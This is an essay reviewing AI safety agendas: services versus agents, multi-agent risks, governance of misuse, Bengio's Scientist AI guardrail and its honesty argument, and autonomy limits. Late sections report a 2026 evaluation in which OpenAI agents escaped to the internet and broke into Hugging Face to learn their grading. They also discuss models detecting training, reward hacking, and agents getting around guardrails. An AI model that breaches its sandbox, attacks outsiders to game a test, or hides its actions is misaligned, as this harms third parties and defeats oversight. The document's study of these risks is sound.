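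*Announcing the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group* describes a project called "Ecosystems of AI services", inspired by parts of Drexler's model. In the project's scenario, many systems differ in power, specialisation and agency, and no single agent is strong enough to take over the rest. This scenario assumes less than Drexler's forecast does, because some of the systems may be agents with goals of their own, as long as none dominates.

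The group also considers the people in the system. Under some definitions of alignment, an AI system that seems successfully aligned would have a reason to make its user's wishes more consistent, presumably because consistent wishes are easier to serve. The group thinks this pressure on people is potentially dangerous and has been studied too little. A researcher who treats the user as a fixed source of instructions would miss it.

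### Many people, many systems

Critch and Krueger (2020) reached a similar view by a different route. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, which cites no work by Drexler, they start from human extinction and ask which directions in technical AI research might help prevent it. They define an AI system as any collection of one or more automated decision-making units, whether or not the units cooperate and regardless of who built them. They chose this definition so that their arguments would apply equally to tools, agents and "societies of machines".

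They avoid the idea of superintelligence for the same reason. They worry instead about prepotence. An AI technology is prepotent if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, and no group of people could stop or reverse the change even if all of them agreed to. A system could be prepotent without being cleverer than people in general, just as a virus can destroy a large organism by copying itself faster than the immune system can respond.

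Critch and Krueger describe the use of AI as delegation and sort it by the number of people and systems involved, with the people first. Finance gives an easy illustration:

- Single/single: one investor uses one trading program.
- Single/multi: one investor uses several programs that affect each other.
- Multi/single: several partners share one program and disagree about its instructions.
- Multi/multi: many investors run many programs in the same market.

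Most technical work on catastrophic risk had dealt with the single/single case. Critch and Krueger think this case would not last. If someone develops a powerful system that does what one person wants, outsiders will want a share in controlling it, and its creators may disagree over how to use it. The creators can also sell copies, and competitors will try to reproduce what it does. Critch and Krueger call this the multiplicity thesis. Unlike Drexler's forecast, it does not depend on how developers build AI, because even a unified agent would soon have rivals and several would-be owners.

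A catastrophe could then happen even if no single developer had made a dangerous system. In one of their scenarios, Group A deploys a system that manages machine learning projects online but lacks one crucial ability. Group B publishes an algorithm that supplies it. Group A's system finds the algorithm, gains the ability and becomes prepotent, and neither group has done any safety work on the combination.

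Another of their scenarios is slower. Idealistic founders set up companies that run without people, first in fields such as finance and manufacturing, later in mining, oil and forestry. If these companies come to trade mainly with each other and can expand without human workers or customers, people lose the bargaining power that comes from having something to trade. Even if each founder got exactly the company he or she wanted, the companies' waste and use of resources could then make the Earth uninhabitable for humans, who, unlike machines, need a narrow range of temperature, air, water and food.

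Whether anyone needs to prepare for systems of many AIs now depends on how well institutions would cope without new technical tools. The paper gives both hopeful and gloomy examples. In 1987, governments agreed to end production of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, fourteen years after scientists discovered the problem. Engineers manage the basic protocols of the internet through a body with no formal hierarchy. On the other hand, the trading algorithms of competing firms produced the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, and the armies of the First World War had modern weapons long before they had tactics to match. The ozone example is encouraging only if there are also about fourteen years between the warning about AI and the harm.

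Critch and Krueger make a value judgement that it is wise to think through the multi/multi case in technical detail before the world becomes so unstable that we need the answers. They decline to predict which case will prove right. This argument from precaution supports having some people work on the problem, but it doesn't show that many people should leave other work for it, and Critch and Krueger say they are not ranking their research directions against each other.

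"AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety" describes 29 research directions, each with a motivating scenario and a discussion of possible side effects. It groups them by whether one or several people delegate to one or several AI systems. Within each group, the directions cover how people can understand AI systems, instruct them, and keep or regain control when understanding and instruction fail. Twelve directions concern one person and one system, including transparency, preference learning and ways to shut a system down or hand over control. Thirteen involve either several people or several systems, and only four involve both. One of these four is "human-compatible equilibria", where an equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour that no participant would gain by being the only one to change.

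The balance makes sense because they expect progress on single/single delegation to improve understanding of the cases with several people or several systems, and progress on those to help with the multi/multi case. Work on a single AI system would then keep much of its value in a world of many systems, although it would not be enough. They also warn that a safety technique that works on present systems may fail on more powerful ones and leave people with a false sense of security.

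Drexler sees separate services as a resource because they can check each other, while Critch and Krueger see more systems and more owners mainly as added complexity. Both can be right about different arrangements. A hospital chooses how its services interact when it assigns one to check another, but competing hospitals have made no such choice when their services bid for the same scarce drug.

### A ranking of research areas

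Later in 2020, one of the two authors did rank areas of research, in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (Critch, 2020). Critch considered fields that already had groups of researchers publishing results, and scored each on how much it helps existential safety, how much it teaches the researcher, and how neglected it is. He formed most of these views while writing the earlier report.

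Andrew Critch thinks that alignment research alone will not prevent extinction, because it tends to focus on one person and one AI system. His main strategy, which relies on governance, is for researchers to anticipate what the public and governments will demand of AI, such as fairness or not endangering humanity, and then develop the technical means to meet those demands. A demand is easier to turn into a professional standard or a law once researchers have shown that developers can meet it.

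The scores for helpfulness, out of ten, follow from this strategy:

| Research area | Score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Preference learning (inferring what people want) | 1 | Companies already have a strong incentive to do it |
| Robustness in unfamiliar conditions | 1 | The same |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning (several programs learning together by trial and error) | 2 | Its main use seems to be deploying fleets of agents, which may be dangerous |
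| Agent foundations (the theory of rational agents) | 3 | Anyone can use the resulting knowledge, for good or harm |
| Minimising side effects | 4 | Could prevent accidents and harm to outsiders |
| Fairness | 6 | Meets an existing public demand, and makes researchers think about whole societies |
| Human–robot interaction | 6 | Makes researchers think about real people and their vulnerabilities |
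| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | 7 | Could help to automate governance when events move too fast for people |
| Accountability | 8 | Accountable systems are a step towards accountable technology companies |
| Interpretability | 8 | Lets developers judge their systems, and lets rival institutions cooperate |

Critch ranks multi-agent reinforcement learning near the bottom, although he believes that safety depends on interactions among many systems. The groups it studies usually include no humans, so success makes groups of agents easier to deploy without making them any better for people. The field might produce more cooperative agents, but he sees risks in that too, such as agents cooperating with each other at everyone else's expense. Advice to "study many AIs" is therefore too vague, since it covers both the work he rates highest and some that he rates close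 to useless.

Interpretability scores high more for political reasons than for engineering ones. Suppose two countries run their power grids with AI and want to agree not to attack each other's grids. If inspectors can see what an AI system is set up to do, the two governments have a way to verify the agreement. Critch thinks this kind of cooperation may be the most important reason for interpretability research, ahead of its usefulness to developers.

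Critch's lowest scores conflict with Drexler's recommendations. Drexler wanted predictive models of human approval early, but Critch gives preference learning, which is closely related, one point out of ten. Neither doubts that such models are useful, but Critch expects companies to build them anyway because customers want products that understand them. Shah disagreed with how Critch weighed these risks against those of governance. The helpfulness scores in Critch's table already partly reflect what others will do, so multiplying them by his separate neglectedness scores could count companies' incentives twice.

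The numbers are one person's judgement from 2020 and depend heavily on his view that governance is the harder part. Someone else could agree that there will be many AI systems but expect companies to neglect the difficult cases of preference learning, where a system behaves well in every test and badly afterwards. That person would reverse much of the table.

### Groups of agents

More recent agendas drop the assumption that the parts of the system are bounded services. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) classifies failures by what the agents have an incentive to do. Agents that share a goal may still fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and some may collude when their users need them to compete. The paper also lists seven risk factors, including unequal information, selection pressures and the emergence of agency in a group as a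 whole, and suggests research on each. A shared convention about who gives way would be enough to stop two delivery robots from blocking each other in a corridor, whereas stopping two pricing programs that have learned to keep prices high would require a way to break up their cooperation.

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues consider the possibility that general intelligence first appears in a group of agents with complementary skills, though no single agent has it. They call this a patchwork AGI. Drexler similarly describes general ability spread over many systems, but he thinks services without goals of their own can do most of the work. The patchwork idea is about agents, so it remains relevant if he is wrong about that.

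Testing and aligning each agent separately would not be enough for such a group. Tomašev and colleagues want researchers to design virtual "sandbox economies", partly or wholly closed off from the real one, where agents trade under market rules. Auditing, reputation systems and oversight would keep the group in check. Dennis had a similar idea in 2020, a society of AIs with institutions that AI researchers help to build. The designers would also have to measure effects on people who take no part in the trading, because an audit of every transaction in the bread shop could still miss the twenty customers who went home without a loaf.

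## Governing what people do with AI services

The bread shop turns customers away although everyone involved wants to sell bread. A service can also do harm while working as its makers intended, because its user wants something harmful. Drexler highlights such human choices in his preface, where he also writes that advanced AI may play a pivotal part in solving the problems AI creates.

A bounded service has no aims beyond its task, so the aim comes from whoever sets the task. Making a code-writing service more reliable makes it more useful to thieves as well as to banks. Someone who considers such misuse the main danger would work on access rules (who may use a service, and for what), monitoring for signs of harmful use, liability for damage, and defences that make attacks less likely to succeed. The problem extends beyond crime, since Drexler also lists disruptive and addictive applications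 as hazards.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reach similar priorities in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), with an argument that does not depend on whether AI comes as services or as agents. They expect AI to spread as earlier general-purpose technologies did. Narayanan told the political scientist Yascha Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), that AI may change the world as much as electricity did, but over decades, because so many things have to go right before a new capability affects the economy. He and Kapoor expect people to stay in control of important decisions during that time, and the most important risks to come from people and organisations using AI to advance their own interests. They leave out military AI, which they think needs its own analysis.

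### Defences outside the model

Developers try to prevent misuse mainly by training models to refuse harmful requests. Narayanan and Kapoor think this cannot be the primary defence, because whether a request is harmful depends on context that the model often lacks. They give the example of a criminal who wants to trick an employee into revealing a password. He scans social media for personal details, picks a target, has a model write a persuasive email, and uses the stolen password to get in. Only the attacker's own program connects these steps. The model receives just the request for an email, which could also have come from a marketing department.

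Monitoring also lacks context. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day, ten of them from criminals, and a filter catches nine in ten criminal requests but wrongly stops one in a thousand honest ones. Each day it would block nine criminal requests and about a thousand honest ones. The company could give the filter more context, such as each customer's browsing history. But this violates a basic principle of computer security, that a program should have access only to what its job requires, and it creates a new collection of private data that someone could steal.

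Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most of the effort to go into defences downstream of the model, at the points where an attacker has to reach a victim. Against fraudulent emails, these are mail filters, browsers that block malicious websites, secure operating systems and staff training. Engineers developed them over decades against human attackers, and they work whether a person or a model wrote the email. To stop bioweapons, Narayanan and Kapoor would check purchases and screen orders for materials. They don't oppose alignment training, which has made language models less offensive and makes misuse somewhat harder for casual attackers.

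Narayanan and Kapoor also want defenders to have capable AI, because the owner of a system can use it to find and repair faults before an attacker finds them. Google, for instance, added language models to its fuzzing tools, which feed a program unusual inputs to expose its faults. If developers train models to be useless at finding faults, defenders lose the tool while determined attackers train their own. Narayanan and Kapoor would judge AI by its effect on the balance between attack and defence in each field, not only by how much it helps attackers.

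They expect the same defences to protect against misaligned AI, since a hardened power grid is harder to damage whether the intruder is a person or a program. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could establish whether it is. Early in 2025, astronomers gave an asteroid named YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then ruled out an impact. An alignment researcher could accept this comparison and still ask for more funding, because the astronomers had to make those measurements to rule out the impact.

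### Resilience and what it would replace

The policy that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend is resilience, the capacity of a system to deal with harm. They take the idea from Marchant and Stevens, who distinguish four approaches to a new technology: analysing its risks in advance, taking precautions, holding people liable, and building resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor think the risks of AI are too hard to identify before deployment for advance analysis or precaution to work well. They rate liability higher, but a victim may be unable to show what caused the harm, and fear of lawsuits may hold back useful products. Resilience means acting before the harm in order to limit the damage when it comes. They sort the measures into four groups:

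- Protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets.
- Building the capacity to respond, for example through research on risks, transparency rules for developers and technical expertise in government.
- Preparing for particular dangers, for example through early warning systems, legal protection for whistleblowers, and incentives for defenders to adopt AI.
- Spreading control more widely, for example by releasing models openly and having several regulators instead of one.

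They expect the first three groups to help regardless of what form AI takes. The fourth could make a superintelligent system harder to contain, so they advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course.

This advice follows from Narayanan and Kapoor's view of how governments should deal with uncertainty. Much of the case for agent alignment relies on multiplying a probability of catastrophe by an enormous loss. They reject this calculation because there are no similar past events or precise model from which to derive the probability, and forecasters' estimates can differ by orders of magnitude. They prefer policies that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them are wrong. Open release does badly by this test because nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it, whereas a government can revoke a licence.

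Resilience competes with nonproliferation, the policy of limiting how many people can obtain powerful AI. Governments can do this by controlling chip exports, licensing developers or banning open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Narayanan and Kapoor think such limits cannot last, because many people know how to build models and training keeps getting cheaper. The limits also leave society dependent on a few models, so a flaw in one exposes every product built on it, much as computer worms in the 2000s could spread through the many machines running Microsoft Windows.

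Narayanan and Kapoor count some technical safety work as nonproliferation. They generally oppose removing dual-use knowledge from models, preventing other companies from adapting a model through further training, and leaving safety decisions to a model because its developer has trained it to follow central policies. They also think safety research focuses too much on what models could do and too little on what happens once people use them. Researchers know very little about how criminals actually use AI. The best-known collection of cases, the AI Incident Database, draws on news reports, so its contents depend on what journalists choose to cover. One study of actual use looked at 78 election deepfakes, and *At a glance* lists it among Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essays.

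They ask for more research money overall, not for an end to alignment funding, and Narayanan told Mounk that existential threats are a valid worry and that he is glad people study them. Their argument is also narrower than its title may suggest. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, notes that it does not apply to laws against harms that generative AI already causes, such as deepfakes and misinformation.

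One can also support much of the policy without accepting the comparison with earlier technologies. *AI is not normal technology* rejects that comparison but argues that the policy conclusions may be correct precisely because AI is not normal. It argues that a country cannot safely slow its own defences while its adversaries are getting better at attack. But it also argues that the United States and its allies should keep control of the technology's direction, which fits poorly with releasing models to everyone.

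### Why governments neglect resilience

The journalist Derek Thompson accepted much of this economic picture but thought AI's unpredictable new abilities justify extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in May 2026 with the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They consider an intervention more extraordinary the more it targets harms that have not yet happened, restricts people who did not cause them, and bypasses normal lawmaking. They don't rule out such action but want a stronger justification for it.

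They mainly compare AI with nuclear weapons. Nuclear nonproliferation took a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and it was enforceable only because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no equivalent bottleneck. They estimate that openly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. Restrictions can therefore gain a few months, which are useful if defenders repair their systems in that time. For a longer delay, governments would have to keep extending their powers over what people may publish and build.

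American history has precedents for both sides. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making instructions online. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped a crime. The government also restricted encryption software for fear that criminals would use it, but later relented, and encryption became the basis of online banking. However, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that terrorism with dynamite led Americans to accept much wider surveillance by the FBI.

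Even if resilience is cheaper and works better than restrictions, governments fund little of it. Kapoor and Narayanan attribute this to the number of people who have to act. A legislature must provide the money, agencies must cooperate, and hospitals, schools and power companies must improve their own security, whereas a president can restrict a handful of AI companies alone. Restrictions are also satisfying because the burden falls on the companies that create the risk. For someone deciding where to work, the neglect of resilience is a reason to choose governance of use, but the same obstacles may defeat their efforts too.

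### When nobody asked for the attack

The strongest test of these views came in 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI agents in an evaluation reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. Part of what followed supports the case against restricting access. The Trump administration had made OpenAI and Anthropic limit their models' cybersecurity capabilities as a condition of release. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* (2026) reports that Hugging Face could not use those companies' best models to defend itself and had to use Chinese ones instead.

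The attack itself is harder to fit into a theory about human choices, because no user had requested it. In September, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) conceded in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is developing and testing a model, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. In 2025 they had expected companies to take these precautions mainly because of market forces, reasoning that poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. That may hold for a product on sale, but an agent in a test has no customers who could leave over its errors.

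Kapoor and Narayanan now want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they want policymakers to make that liability clear. They also ask for investment in AI control, meaning security measures that keep agents from doing harm. They think known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but they do not expect today's methods to remain adequate as agents improve. Researchers need to develop better methods for more capable agents, known methods need to be turned into usable tools, and companies need rules that make their staff use them.

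They think additional money is likely to do more good in control than in alignment. They still want society to prepare for specific dangers, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and military AI, and they do not treat every escaped agent as a catastrophe. But controlling agents is now one of their investment priorities, which brings them closer to people who expect unified agents than a programme about human misuse would suggest. The incident also supports their claim that warnings come early, since the agents were bad at hiding their actions and were still far from causing serious harm.

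### Human safety problems

Wei Dai, a writer on AI safety who had read Drexler's report in draft, thought it was too narrow to treat what humans might choose to do with AI as the main problem. He preferred to ask how to design systems of people and AI together to minimize total risk. AI may put people in situations where their values and judgement fail, even if no one intends harm, and Dai calls such failures human safety problems.

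He describes them using a machine-learning term, distributional shift, which means that a system faces conditions unlike those it was trained on. An image classifier trained on daylight photographs, for example, may fail at night. People also learned to judge under particular conditions, which AI could change quickly. Someone who has always trusted advisers who know her well may trust an AI service that knows her better than her family does, regardless of how good its advice is. Access rules would not stop her, because neither she nor her request is unusual.

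Drexler had told Dai that he considered these problems "critically important", so Dai was disappointed to find only three short paragraphs about them in the final report. Dai acknowledged that many other people in AI safety also discussed only misuse.

Dai was also worried about who would feel responsible. If the danger lies in what people do with services, a developer can reason that she is building only one service among many, that others will build the rest anyway, and that how people use hers is someone else's problem. Developers can also avoid responsibility by blaming the AI. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, argues in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that talk of rogue agents lets the company escape blame for neglecting basic engineering. Making companies liable would remove that excuse, but it would do little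 about Dai's human safety problems, where there may be no single injury for a court to trace to a product.

Shah was more hopeful. The services model already relies on services that test other services and check whether people would approve of their objectives. He thought it would be fairly easy to add others that estimate how disruptive a new technology will be, point out people's blind spots, or warn that a plan would close off future options. He asked Dai for a list of services that would help.

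Dai asked how anyone would build a service that predicts how disruptive a technology will be. It would have few past cases to learn from, and those may be little help in predicting the effects of a new technology in a new social situation. A narrow system could easily miss whatever is new. A general reasoner might do better, but by the time one exists, AI will already have produced many technologies that are risky for people to face. A general reasoner could also replace many of the separate services, so the world would no longer fit Drexler's model. And nobody would know whether to believe its warnings unless it was trustworthy.

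Shah admitted that he could not say how to implement such services but accepted the rest of the argument. He wanted to collect ideas before asking whether they were feasible, while Dai feared that imagining helpful services would make people complacent. Language models have since made the general reasoner the more relevant case. A ministry can now ask a language model what effects a new technology is likely to have. But the companies developing that technology can use the same model, and the ministry still has to decide whether to trust its answer.

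The exchange also raised a problem for access rules. Shah pictured the services model as a tree in which a large task is divided into smaller ones, and simple services at the bottom perform them. Dai replied that the services most important for safety may appear only near the top of the tree, after many others exist, or may never appear. By then the simpler services would be widely used and hard to restrict. Shah agreed. If Dai is right, people who want protective services in time have to develop them deliberately, before there is demand for them.

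### Two budgets for a protein-design service

Suppose a company sells a service that designs proteins. A customer describes what the protein should do, and the service returns a sequence. The customer then orders the matching DNA from a synthesis company and makes the protein in a laboratory. One customer wants an antidote to snake venom and another wants a poison. A grant-maker who gives priority to use and one who gives priority to agent alignment might divide their money like this:

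| | Priority on use | Priority on agent alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Main fear | A customer asks for something dangerous | The system pursues an aim that its developers did not intend |
| At the design company | Checks on customers, records of requests, a way to report suspicious ones | Interpretability research, and tests of whether the system behaves the same when it seems unobserved |
| At the synthesis company | Screening of DNA orders, including AI that estimates the risk of new sequences | Screening, as a second line of defence |
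| In the wider world | Tracking of dangerous materials, and trusted experts who try to get past every check | Research on how to keep later, more independent versions to their task |

In the middle column, the measures outside the design company follow the biosecurity proposals of Kapoor and Narayanan, who point out that such measures help whether or not an attacker uses AI. They argue that a design is still a long way from a weapon, because the attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill that is hard to learn from text. The alignment column illustrates how that view would apply to this service.

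Both grant-makers should fund DNA screening, because it could stop a poison that a customer requested as well as a dangerous sequence that a misaligned system had put into an honest customer's order. But if the design service is better at predicting what proteins do than the screening program is, a poison unlike any known one may pass, whether the customer or the system was responsible. Both grant-makers would therefore have reason to fund better screening before better design.

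Neither budget covers the case of a customer who orders a harmless protein that takes away the feeling of grief. The customer means well, the system produces what was ordered, and the screening program finds no poison. Whether people would be wise to use the protein is the kind of question Dai had in mind. It would need a third grant, for research on how people can judge choices they have never faced.

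For a service that only returns sequences, the first budget looks better spent, because the system has few opportunities to act on an aim of its own. This would change if the company upgraded the product to plan experiments, order its own DNA and revise its designs for months without supervision. The screening would still be useful, but the system could choose its own orders and learn which ones pass. The second grant-maker's research would then apply directly to the product, unless rules or the company's design choices kept it from becoming an agent.

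## Building non-agentic AI and preventing agents

If a company lets its protein-design service plan experiments and order DNA for months on its own, it has built something close to a unified agent. Drexler expected little demand for giving services this much autonomy, but the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio thinks the industry is already doing it. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues write that the leading AI companies increasingly aim to build generalist agents, which would plan and act across almost all the tasks people perform.

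They do not share Drexler's forecast, but they agree with much of his recommendation. They think agents are coming and are dangerous, but that people can still choose not to build them. They therefore recommend that researchers develop non-agentic AI, which answers, predicts or explains without pursuing goals of its own in the world, and that governments restrain agents.

On this view, companies are heading for agents and have little reason to fund non-agentic AI, so the recommended work looks more neglected than it does on Drexler's forecast. Bengio acknowledges in Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) that most leading laboratories are still pursuing agents, under pressure to make quick profits and cut costs.

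### How the Scientist AI works

Bengio and colleagues call their alternative the Scientist AI. They break agency down into intelligence, affordances (the actions open to a system) and goal-directedness (preferring some outcomes to others), and treat each as a matter of degree. They claim an AI system needs all three to pose the dangers they describe, so removing one would prevent most of the risk of losing control. The Scientist AI would be highly intelligent but have no goals, and its only action would be to report probabilities.

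The design has two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. Each theory *T* gets a weight that depends on its length and on the data *D*:

weight of *T* ∝ 2^(−length of *T* in bits) × P(*D* | *T*)

The first factor favours short theories, since each extra bit halves a theory's weight. The second favours theories that make the observed data probable. The inference machine finds the probability of an answer by taking a weighted average of the theories' predictions.

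Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether a new protein is toxic, and only two theories fit its data. Theory A is two bits shorter than theory B, so it starts with four times the weight, but the data are four times as probable under B, so the two theories end up with equal weight. If the chance of toxicity is 1% under A and 41% under B, the inference machine averages them and outputs 21%. Ordinary training could have produced a model that relies on A alone and outputs 1%, even though B is equally well supported.

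Nobody can list every possible theory, so neural networks would approximate both steps. The world model could also generate artificial examples for training the inference machine. Bengio and colleagues compare this to Go, whose rules fit on a page of code. Playing well takes a large network, but the network can learn from games that the rules generate. Bengio and colleagues concede that researchers have so far tried these methods only on short theories in narrow fields.

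People lie and make mistakes, so the system should not assume that what they write is true. If the training data contain the sentence "AI will never surpass humans", the system should accept as fact only that somebody wrote it. It assigns a separate probability to the sentence being true. A language model trained only to continue text learns what people would say next, including lies.

The Scientist AI could also serve as a guardrail, a program that checks another system's actions before they take effect. Suppose an agent in the laboratory proposes to make the protein:

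1. The world model generates plausible readings of the safety rule. "Do no harm", for example, might or might not cover laboratory animals.
2. The inference machine estimates the probability that the action would violate at least one of these readings.
3. The guardrail blocks the action if the probability is above a threshold. With a threshold of 5%, a 21% chance of toxicity would be enough.

In the near term, Bengio and colleagues would adapt an existing language model to serve as the guardrail. Over a longer period, they would train a Scientist AI from scratch to avoid the human drives that a language model may have picked up from its training text. They want to pursue both plans at once so that the best available protection is ready whenever dangerous agents appear. In either case, the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent, which might otherwise find ways around it.

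They also think scientific research doesn't require agents. The Scientist AI would look for the experiment most likely to distinguish between competing theories, such as a cell test for which theories A and B predict different results. People would then carry out the experiment.

### Keeping goals out of training

A system that only answers questions can still change the world. An election forecast may affect how people vote. If developers rewarded a predictor for long-term accuracy, it could learn to give answers that make the world more predictable. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose training the system on a fixed body of data and giving it no memory between questions. When a forecast could fulfil itself, they would ask the system what would happen if nobody saw its answer.

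*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops these precautions into a formal argument. Its main requirement is consequence-invariance, which means that developers may not reward, rank or select a predictor for the effects of its answers. Developers may not choose between two saved versions by comparing their errors after release, because the version with fewer errors might have made its own forecasts come true. They may still record what happened and include it as evidence in the data for a later training run.

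The paper then sets an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*

*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group whose members score about equally well in training, before training favours some over others. *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

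The inequality follows almost directly from the definitions, so the safety case depends on both quantities being small. Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be small because the catastrophes they consider would require a predictor to underestimate risk in a coordinated way across many questions, and very few patterns of error do that. They expect *C* to be small because consequence-invariant training never rewards such a pattern. Both reasons are plausible, but nobody has measured either quantity for a real system. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's announcement of the paper, mentions proposed experiments to test the assumptions.

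The argument covers only hidden goals in the predictor itself, not errors about the protein that come from too little data, a customer who wants a poison, or an agent that somebody builds on top of the predictor. The step that separates facts from claims in the training data is also incomplete. Bengio and colleagues specify what it has to achieve but do not supply a finished algorithm.

Consequence-invariance also restricts how a company does business. If it sells several versions of a predictor and keeps the one customers like best, it is selecting for the effects of the answers. The formal argument would then no longer apply, even if the engineers had trained each version correctly. Drexler warned about the same selection pressure on advice services.

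### LawZero's work so far

Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025 to develop the Scientist AI. In TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*, he said that people don't need agentic systems to benefit from AI. According to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, LawZero started with $30 million and more than a dozen researchers. It planned to demonstrate the method, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the largest models.

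Much of LawZero's published work is theory. Besides the proposal and the formal argument, it has produced a non-technical overview and an experiment on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked it which sentence that was. The models identified the sentence easily, often with perfect accuracy. Some could also learn to distinguish two kinds of disturbance, one of which developers have used during training. The researchers discuss whether a model might use such a signal to recognise that it is in training. If so, it could behave differently after release. The experiment is more informative about the risks of current models than about whether the Scientist AI would work.

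None of these publications tests a complete Scientist AI. In July 2026, LawZero announced that NVIDIA was donating computing resources, which LawZero will use to train and evaluate core components at scale (LawZero, 2026).

LawZero has since changed its timetable and now aims for results that could have an effect earlier, starting with a way of training AI that does not almost systematically lead to reward hacking. Bengio said in CBS News' *We're racing towards huge dangers* that the attack on Hugging Face, among other events, had made him expect serious trouble sooner.

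LawZero also describes agentic extensions of the predictor as a current research direction. The predictor would still have no goals. Separate code, which people can inspect, would choose the actions, and a guardrail would check them. This way of building a safe agent differs from training one to have the right goals, but somebody would still have to keep the agent's actions in line with its users' intentions.

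### Limiting a combination of abilities

A safer alternative does not stop anyone from building agents. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) therefore wants governments to prevent AI systems that combine high autonomy (acting independently), high generality (adapting to a broad range of tasks) and high intelligence (being good at cognitive work). A chess program can beat every human player without being dangerous in this way, because it can only play chess.

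Instead of such systems, Aguirre recommends Tool AI, which enhances people's abilities and stays under their control. His definition is looser than Bengio's because it allows a tool to have goals. It includes "competent but narrow and controllable agents", so a self-driving car could qualify.

He proposes four kinds of rule:

- Developers would measure and report the computation they use to train and run AI, in a standard way that others can verify.
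- Governments would cap both amounts by law and through security features built into AI chips.
- Developers of systems with all three properties would be strictly liable, which means they would pay for harm even if they had taken care. Makers of more limited systems would be exempt from this rule.
- The most dangerous systems would need strong guarantees of safety and control before anyone developed them.

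The cap on running AI matters because a finished model can solve harder problems if it computes for longer. Aguirre estimates that OpenAI's o3 model probably used 10²¹ to 10²² arithmetic operations on each puzzle in a well-known reasoning test, while training the earlier GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵. At that rate, solving 2,000 to 20,000 puzzles takes as much computation as training GPT-4, and a cap on training alone would not have limited that use.

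Aguirre puts limits ahead of agent alignment because he thinks many dangers would remain even if researchers solved alignment. A few companies could still take over much of the economy, or rival states could go to war over the technology. He leaves open the possibility of building more independent systems later, once people understand them well enough and can govern them. His plan therefore calls for research on verifying computation and on making powerful tools controllable, and leaves time for work on alignment.

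### Five levels of control

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, start from who controls a program while it runs. They work at Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents later broke into. Their scale, slightly reworded, has five levels:

| Level | What the model decides | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | The whole course of the program |
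| Router | Which of several paths the program takes | What happens on each path |
| Tool call | Which tool to use, and with what inputs | What the tools do |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, in what order, and when to stop | Which functions are available |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing, because the system is in control |

They oppose only the last level. At the first four levels, developers control the code an agent can use, so they can, for instance, stop it from contacting outsiders. At the last level, an agent writes and runs its own code and may find a way around such a barrier.

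Mitchell and colleagues reached this view by collecting claims about agents from research, marketing, industry surveys and news reports, and sorting the benefits and risks by the values they affect. They concluded that risks to privacy, security and safety grow as users give up control. Efficiency may improve or suffer, since an agent can do more work but can also make a chain of errors that takes a long time to undo. This method is good for identifying kinds of harm, but it does not show how often harm occurs at each level. It is therefore better support for general caution about autonomy than for a ban that begins exactly at the fifth level.

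They want developers to adopt a scale of this kind, and they want policymakers and engineers to give people reliable ways to override an agent. They also ask for new methods to verify that an agent stays within its limits. To show why human control matters, they cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error.

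### Where a rule could draw the line

Drexler could not find a "bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, so a simple test for banned agents can prohibit safe systems and allow unsafe ones. Many coding assistants write a short program and run it to see whether it works. This makes them fully autonomous agents on the scale above, although Aguirre lists advanced coding assistants among his tools. But a protein agent that spends months planning, placing orders and making payments, using only functions its developers supplied, counts only as a multi-step agent and would escape the ban.

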